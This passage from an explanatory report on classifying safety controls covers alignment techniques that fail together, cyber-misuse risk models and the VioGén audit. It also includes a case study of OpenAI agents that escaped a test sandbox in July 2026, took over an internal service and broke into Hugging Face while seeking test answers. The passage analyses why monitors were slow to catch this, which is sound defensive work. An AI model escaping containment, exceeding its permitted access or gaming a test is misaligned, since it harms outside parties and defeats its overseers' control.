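The test involved only one model and one automated attacker, so its exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, it suggests that buying a second filter from a different supplier may help less than expected, because the same attacks will be hard for both filters to block. The company should also test both filters with the same prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* distinguishes this from attacking each defence separately, since a prompt written to fool one filter may not fool the other.

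### Controls at different stages

Controls at different stages usually have less in common than controls at the same stage. For example, two filters read the same text and look for the same signs of an attack, while a nurse using a paper form doesn't need to know that the attacker used AI.

| Pair of controls | Stages | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests and filter on answers | Event and event | A language that neither filter can read |
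| Classifier and server updates | Event and consequence | An expert who can reword requests and also find new flaws |
| Server updates and connected backups | Consequence and impact | An attacker who controls the network, or a shortage of technicians |
| Classifier and paper forms | Event and impact | Nothing obvious |

Suppose attackers lock the backups in a quarter of breaches. The share of those breaches that delay treatment returns to 0.3, so the average share across all breaches is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. The yearly figure rises from 0.05 to 0.075, even though patching and backups act on different links.

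It helps to check whether any two controls rely on the same people, equipment, software, data or assumptions. Shared assumptions are the easiest to miss. If everyone at a hospital assumes that attacks come from outside, an employee with a valid password may get past several controls at once.

### Alignment techniques that would fail together

Dung and Mai apply this reasoning to techniques for aligning AI systems with human intentions. In their example, ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1, which is ten times the probability of failure when relying on one technique that fails with probability 0.01.

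They compared seven techniques against seven *failure modes*, conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training methods. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), another AI system does the rating. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

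Dung and Mai concluded that all three could fail for the same five reasons:

- the models' abilities increase suddenly or become extreme;
- a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it;
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

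RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. A developer that uses all three techniques therefore has much less protection than three independent techniques would provide.

Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering a better pair. In a debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model. In *representation engineering*, developers find and change the internal signals that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Of the seven failure modes, only the last in the list above clearly affects both. But debate is largely unproven, since Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained with it.

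Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They didn't estimate how likely any of the conditions are, so a technique with one very likely failure mode could be worse than one with five unlikely ones. Their table and text are also inconsistent on some entries for two of the techniques. Their conclusion about RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation is more convincing because all three adjust a model in similar ways after its main training. They left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, but think these could add a lot to a layered defence because they are so different from the techniques analysed.

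### Where the numbers come from

Each figure in the hospital chain would need its own source:

| Figure | Possible source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts a year | The company's records of misuse | They leave out attempts that nobody noticed |
| 0.02 get usable help | Tests by paid attackers | Real attackers may find better methods |
| 0.025 lead to a breach | Incident records and security tests | Hospitals may not report or even notice an attack |
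| 0.1 delay treatment | Drills and past outages | A drill is usually shorter and better planned than an attack |
| Half of blocked users go elsewhere | Expert judgement | There may be no data to check it against |

Tests are repeatable but artificial. Incident records describe real attacks, though the most useful records are often private. Ziosi and colleagues suggest using *expert elicitation*, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates, when data are sparse. But they note that researchers have hardly studied how well it works for advanced AI.

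### A quantitative model of cyber misuse

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combined all three kinds of source. Their method has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** They combined types of attacker, target and attack, then removed unrealistic and repetitive combinations. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by states.
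2. **Divide each scenario into factors.** They multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. For the probability of success, they used the steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** They took figures from sources such as security companies, government agencies and past cases, and had a specialist review each scenario.
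4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** They used two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench has 40 competition problems, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws.
5. **Estimate what AI adds.** They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer repeatedly drew possible values for every factor and multiplied them. This produced a range of results for the damage per year.

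In the second step, experts estimated the probability of each attack step given that the previous one had succeeded, so Murray and colleagues could multiply the estimates without assuming that the steps were independent. In the sixth step, the computer took all the values for each draw from a single expert. An expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others too, and mixing experts within a draw would have hidden this correlation.

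For the fifth step, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. This took so long that the researchers covered only one scenario this way, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five invented experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

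In the ransomware scenario, the model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. No single factor explained most of the increase across all seven. The estimated risk fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers. It also fell because of a flaw in the estimates, since the simulated experts often gave a narrower range than the one for risk without AI, which lowered the average.

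Murray and colleagues left out safeguards on AI models, because determined attackers can often get around them or use modified open-weight models. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets full use of an AI system's abilities. In the hospital chain, the 110 attempts with usable help serve a similar purpose. The researchers also left out improvements in defence, counted only financial damage, and warn that their averages may not properly reflect rare catastrophes.

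They advise against using their exact results for decisions, but think comparisons between scenarios could help set priorities. Their estimates for "current" AI are out of date, because models became much better at finding software flaws in 2026. The method is more useful than the results, since a hospital could replace the factors with its own.

### A survey of expert opinion

Expert surveys can also show which controls specialists trust. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey about 27 measures, sent to 303 experts, of whom 76 replied. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four large-scale risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, threats to public safety such as chemical and biological weapons, and discrimination.

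| Measure | Experts who agreed, depending on the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering requests and answers | 51–84% |

These percentages can't be used in the hospital chain, because a measure that 90% of experts agree works could prevent anywhere from a few attacks to almost all of them. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it, so the answers leave out much of what can go wrong with a control. Only 8% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17% of those invited.

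The first three measures in the table mainly detect or evaluate, and the experts may have assumed that someone would act on the results. The survey is a useful record of opinion in 2024, but it doesn't measure how much any control reduces risk.

### False precision

People often object that calculations like these make guesses look like measurements. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. A hospital board that sees "0.05 cases a year" may not realize that the figure was calculated from four guesses.

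Ranges show how uncertain the result is. Suppose the number of attempts could be from 300 to 3,000, and the three fractions could be 0.01–0.05, 0.01–0.05 and 0.05–0.2. Multiplying all the lowest values gives 0.0015 cases a year, and multiplying all the highest gives 1.5. The four figures are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so a simulation like Murray and colleagues' would usually give a narrower range. But even a range a tenth as wide would be too wide to show whether the hospital meets a target of 0.05.

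Some decisions don't need a precise total. Suppose the company and the hospital can together afford either the second filter or faster patching, which would halve the number of breaches again. The better choice depends on how many blocked users find equal help elsewhere:

| Blocked users who get equal help elsewhere | Cases a year with a second filter | Cases a year with faster patching |
|---|---|---|
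| None | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| Half | 0.257 | 0.138 |

Faster patching is better if more than about 5% of blocked users succeed elsewhere, so the choice is the same whether the true share is 30% or 70%. The number of attempts doesn't affect the ranking either, because it raises or lowers both columns equally. The ranking does depend on faster patching halving the number of breaches, so it makes sense to test that before spending the money.

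Numbers also make disagreements easier to resolve. If the company thinks 2% of blocked users go elsewhere and the hospital thinks half do, they know which figure to investigate. If one had only called the risk "low" and the other "high", they might not have discovered why they disagreed.

This defence is weaker when the options address different kinds of harm. Delayed operations and unfair dismissals have no obvious common unit, and any weighting of one against the other is a judgement about what matters. In that case it is better to show the two estimates separately and let the people responsible explain their choice.

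## Checking a classification against real incidents

The company and the hospital now have a chain, a list of controls with a function and stage for each, and an estimate of the remaining risk. A mistake in the classification affects the estimate, so they should check the classification on paper and then try the same method on real incidents.

### Four checks on paper

1. Every pathway has a control.
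2. Every control that detects has a named response.
3. Every claim of elimination states its scope.
4. No control is counted twice.

To check the pathways, the team traces each route from a source to an impact and writes down the controls along it. A route can lack a control even when every cell in the grid of functions and stages is filled. For example, the server update fills the cell for mitigating a breach, but the route through a nurse's password still needs its own control. If the team decides to leave a route open, it should record who accepted the risk and why.

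A named response includes a deadline and states what the team can do without asking anyone else, so "The security team will investigate" doesn't qualify. The company can test a response by sending a practice alert on a Sunday night and timing how long someone takes to close the account.

Someone other than the author should look for a counterexample to each claim that a control eliminates a risk. That person is unlikely to find one for the claim about the hospital's scanner if it covers only remote attacks while the scanner is disconnected.

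Double counting usually happens when two lists use different names for the same control. Suppose the company's engineers list its classifier as an "output filter" and its lawyers list it as "misuse prevention". Anyone who treats these as two independent controls will divide the risk by 10 twice and get 0.005 cases of delayed treatment a year, instead of 0.05. Giving each control a number and an owner makes duplicates easier to spot.

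### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If the classification depends on who did it, other people can't rely on it. Two people should therefore classify the same controls separately, using the same chain and definitions. They should split any combined measures beforehand so that both label the same items.

Suppose they classify 20 controls by function and agree on 16 of them, or 80%. Some of that agreement could be luck, especially if both use one label often. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. These are the invented totals for each person:

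| Function | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 8 | 7 |
| Evaluate | 3 | 4 |
| Mitigate | 8 | 9 |
| Eliminate | 1 | 0 |

If both had handed out these labels at random, the expected agreement would be:

(8 × 7 + 3 × 4 + 8 × 9 + 1 × 0) / (20 × 20) = 0.35

Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

(0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.69

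A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. People often call a value above 0.6 substantial, but that cut-off is a convention. With 20 controls, the approximate 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.42 to 0.96. The pair should calculate a separate kappa for stage, since they may agree on what a control does but not on where it acts.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. Suppose two people each label 19 of 20 controls "mitigate" and one "detect", but choose different controls for "detect". They agree on 90% of the controls, but chance agreement would be 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. It therefore makes sense to report the percentage agreement and the table of labels too.

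A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct. Two engineers from the same company might both place refusal training at the source because it happens during training. Pairing one person from the company with one from the hospital makes a shared mistake like this less likely.

### Settling disputed items

The four disagreements in the example could look like this:

| Control | First person | Second person | How to settle it |
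|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Detect | Evaluate | Find out whether the testers look for single weaknesses or measure a success rate |
| Misuse monitor | Detect | Mitigate | Separate the alert from the account closure |
| Human review of scans | Mitigate | Detect | Check whether the reviewer can block a scan |
| Disconnected scanner | Eliminate | Mitigate | State which attacks the claim covers |

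In each of these disputes, the entry leaves out a fact, so the team doesn't need to vote. If a dispute comes from an unclear definition instead, the team should write a rule and apply it to every control, including those the two people agreed on.

For the disputes that remain, the team can record both labels with the reasons for each, and use the one that implies less protection when it looks for gaps. The pair should test the new rules on a fresh set of controls, because remembering what they decided in discussion will raise their kappa on the original 20 whether or not the rules help.

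### Choosing incidents

The next test is to classify the controls in a real incident. The team will have to identify those controls itself, because incident collections mostly label other things. Golpayegani and colleagues describe the main schemes. One labels an incident's sector, technology, purpose and impacts, and another labels the system's goals, its technology and the technical causes of its failure. A third distinguishes harm that happened from harm that could reasonably have happened, which is useful here because a near miss can also show which controls worked.

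VioGén and the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face are good cases for checking the classification because they are so different. VioGén is a fairly simple scoring system that police have used since 2007, while the attack lasted a few days and involved some of the most capable AI agents of its time.

### VioGén

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes a version of VioGén that used 35 indicators to rate a woman's risk of another assault by her partner or former partner. The rating had five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", and determined how much police protection she got. Officers could raise the rating but not lower it.

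Eticas, which audits algorithms, worked with a foundation that supports survivors of abuse. Eticas had no access to VioGén's data, so it interviewed 31 women, surveyed seven lawyers and analysed public court records. The best-known figure from this work, that officers left 95% of scores unchanged, comes from a 2014 study it cites. Officials later gave about the same figure to the New York Times, whose article appears in the AI Incident Database.

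In the chain for this case, unclear questions are one source, a score that is too low is the harmful event, too little protection is the consequence, and another assault is the impact.

| Control | Function | Stage | What happened | What was changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk questionnaire | Evaluate | Impact | Of 98 women killed, 55 had a score of negligible or low | Developers added a homicide scale in 2019 |
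| Officer's check of the score | Detect | Event | Officers accepted about 95% of scores | The 2025 rules require training on the new protocol |
| Raising the score | Mitigate | Consequence | Officers rarely did it | The same training |
| Repeat assessments | Evaluate | Impact | The lower a woman's score, the longer she waited for the next one | The "unappreciated" level was abolished in 2025 |
| Police protection | Mitigate | Impact | The amount depended on the score | Each of the four remaining levels has compulsory measures |
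| Independent audit | Evaluate | Event | The Interior Ministry didn't take up an offer of one | Eticas carried out its audit from outside |

A score that is too low weakens several of these safeguards at once. This is easy to miss in a plain list of them, which would look reassuring because it includes a standard questionnaire, a human check, repeat assessments and protection. The woman gets less protection, and she may also wait longer for a new assessment. Under the rules Eticas describes, police reassessed low-risk cases every 60 days and extreme ones within 72 hours, so the women who most needed a correction could wait the longest for it. The score could be corrected sooner only if the officer doubted it.

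#### What the 95% can't show

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that officers trusted the system too much. Suppose 60 of 1,000 scores are too low, and officers raise 50 scores and accept the other 95%. If all 50 were too low, the officers caught 83% of the errors. If only 3 were, they caught 5%. To evaluate this control, the Ministry would have to check how often officers raised the scores that were too low.

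The figures on deaths help only a little. In the parts of Spain that use VioGén, Eticas found 126 women who were killed between 2009 and 2019 after going to the police. Eticas treats the 71 who had no protection order as cases that VioGén missed, but the court records don't include the women's scores. Eticas acknowledges that the data also reflect judges' decisions, so a woman could have had a high score and still been refused an order. The chain separates these two failures, because a low score is the event and a refused order is part of the consequence.

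The 98 deaths in the New York Times article came from a judicial review that did include scores. More than half of the women had been rated negligible or low risk, but 43 (44%) had a medium or higher score. From 2015 to 2021, no more than 13% of active cases scored that high. The comparison is rough because the figures may cover different periods, but it suggests that the score contains real information about risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) similarly found almost nobody who thought Spain would be better off without VioGén, although critics said some officers relied on the software blindly.

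#### The authorities' response

The Ministry doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the audit's figures. Eticas says officials welcomed its earlier offer of a free, confidential internal audit but never acted on it. A decision by Spain's transparency council (Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, 2023) quotes an official position that police protocols of this kind are for internal use. This position explains why outsiders see so little of the system, but it doesn't show whether officers question the system's scores.

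The Ministry has since introduced a new version of VioGén and a new protocol, effective from 30 June 2025 (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, *Instrucción 1/2025*, 2025). The instruction attributes the changes to accumulated police experience and the need to merge earlier rules, so it is weak evidence that the audit prompted them. The trade union CCOO reports that the protocol removed the "unappreciated" level, which had applied to about 45% of active cases in 2021. According to Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025), each of the other four levels requires protection and follow-up.

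This is an improvement if women who would have had the lowest score now get more protection. But it acts after the score is assigned, and an officer still has to notice when a woman rated "low" is in serious danger.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, but containment failed. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets and that OpenAI found no malicious intent.

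The timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The date Hugging Face ended the intrusion comes from Dubach's blog summary of the company's report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through an unapproved route, and around this time an internal team notices such access |
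| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
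| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

#### The detection delay

The length of the delay depends on which event it is measured from. The alert on 19 July came 8 days after the agents entered Hugging Face, 11 days after they regained internet access and 54 days after they first had it. After the alert, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests.

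The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym, but no rule required them to stop the test. The missing rule was a weakness too, although all of these figures make detection look like the main one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes the company as having both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

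Stopping that one test in June might not have prevented the attack. Staff responded much more forcefully on 5 July, and the agents still got out again soon after the tests resumed. Preventing the attack would probably have required pausing the tests until someone worked out why the agents kept trying to leave.

#### The controls and what changed

Here the event is the agents leaving their test environment, the consequence is the break-in at Hugging Face, and the impact is the exposure of private data belonging to the company and its users.

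| Control | Function | Stage | What happened | What was changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | Mitigate | Event | Containment failed | OpenAI is adding independent layers of isolation and narrowing network access |
| Safeguards from OpenAI's public products | Mitigate | Event | OpenAI left them out to measure the models' full ability | Models return to use only under restrictions suited to each task |
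| Network monitoring | Detect | Event | It raised alerts before and after the break-in | OpenAI is adding sensors and monitoring more of the models' written reasoning |
| Staff decision to stop a test | Mitigate | Event | In June, staff let the test continue | Staff must pause the activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |
| Repairs after the outage | Mitigate | Event | Agents got out again | OpenAI removed the affected service from the test environment |
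| Hugging Face's cut-off of access | Mitigate | Consequence | It ended the intrusion after two days | Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials |
| Block on running ExploitGym | Eliminate (scope: this test at OpenAI, while blocked) | Source | Not in place | Added from 20 July |
| Halt to training and use of the main model | Eliminate (scope: this model at OpenAI, while halted) | Source | Not in place | Added on 25 July |

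The 30-minute rule most directly addresses what went wrong in June, because it requires a specific response to a detection by a deadline. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity, so the whole process could take about an hour. It is still developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

The training halt shows why a claim of elimination needs to state what it covers and how it can be verified. By 23 July, staff had reported that every task using this family of models was shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found another version still running. The company has also kept the models in restricted storage, so the halt eliminates their activity only while it lasts.

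OpenAI's plan could also lead someone to count the same safeguard twice, because it lists tools for halting tests across the company under both security monitoring and monitoring of the models' reasoning.

OpenAI has blocked ExploitGym, but the pathway check shows a less obvious gap in its plan, which has no separate measure for finding impossible tasks in other tests. OpenAI names impossible tasks as one reason the agents looked for another way to succeed. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Stronger isolation would help contain the agents, but removing impossible tasks would also give them less reason to try to leave.

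### What a plain list would have shown

Before the attack, OpenAI could truthfully have listed isolated environments, restricted internet access, network monitoring and on-call responders as its controls. Classifying them shows that they all act on the event, even though the list looks like a layered defence. Once the agents were out, any further protection therefore depended on an organisation that didn't know about the test.

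Hugging Face did have controls, and it ended the intrusion six days before the 19 July alert at OpenAI. But neither company had all the facts. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI took another three days to discover that its agents were involved. If the two companies had drawn a single chain covering both of them, they might have noticed that nobody was responsible for warning outsiders when a test escaped.

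The classification also could not have revealed the undiscovered flaws in the software supporting the isolated environment. A team could have labelled the environment correctly without knowing about those flaws, and finding them takes security testing. At most, the table could have shown how much depended on one stage, which would have been a good reason to test that stage harder.

VioGén's safeguards cover several stages, but most of them depend on the same score. The plain list doesn't show this weakness, which the team finds only when it asks what each control depends on.

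### Allowing for hindsight

The important gap is easy to find once the outcome is known. The June alert now looks like an obvious reason to stop, but the staff on duty may have seen many alerts from tests that are supposed to involve hacking. If only one in 200 such alerts mattered, letting a test continue could have seemed sensible. It is fairer to ask whether their rules accounted for how bad the one that mattered could be.

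Claims about new controls need the same caution. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved its searches after studying this incident, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the monitor raises. A better test would be on incidents that weren't used to develop the monitor.

Independent reviewers can help if their review covers the relevant period. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis covers how the agents worked together during the attack, but that period excludes both the June alert and the one on 19 July, so the analysis is a poor basis for judging how OpenAI detected the problem and responded.

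To test its method, a team can give a reviewer only documents written before an incident, with the names removed. The team should mix in documents about similar systems that had no known incident and ask the reviewer to list the gaps in each system. Suppose the reviewer finds a detector without a binding response in the system that failed, but also in eight of ten systems that didn't. The gap may still be worth fixing, but no one could have used it to predict which system would fail. For VioGén, the equivalent is to review the scores of women who were never attacked again along with those of women who were killed.
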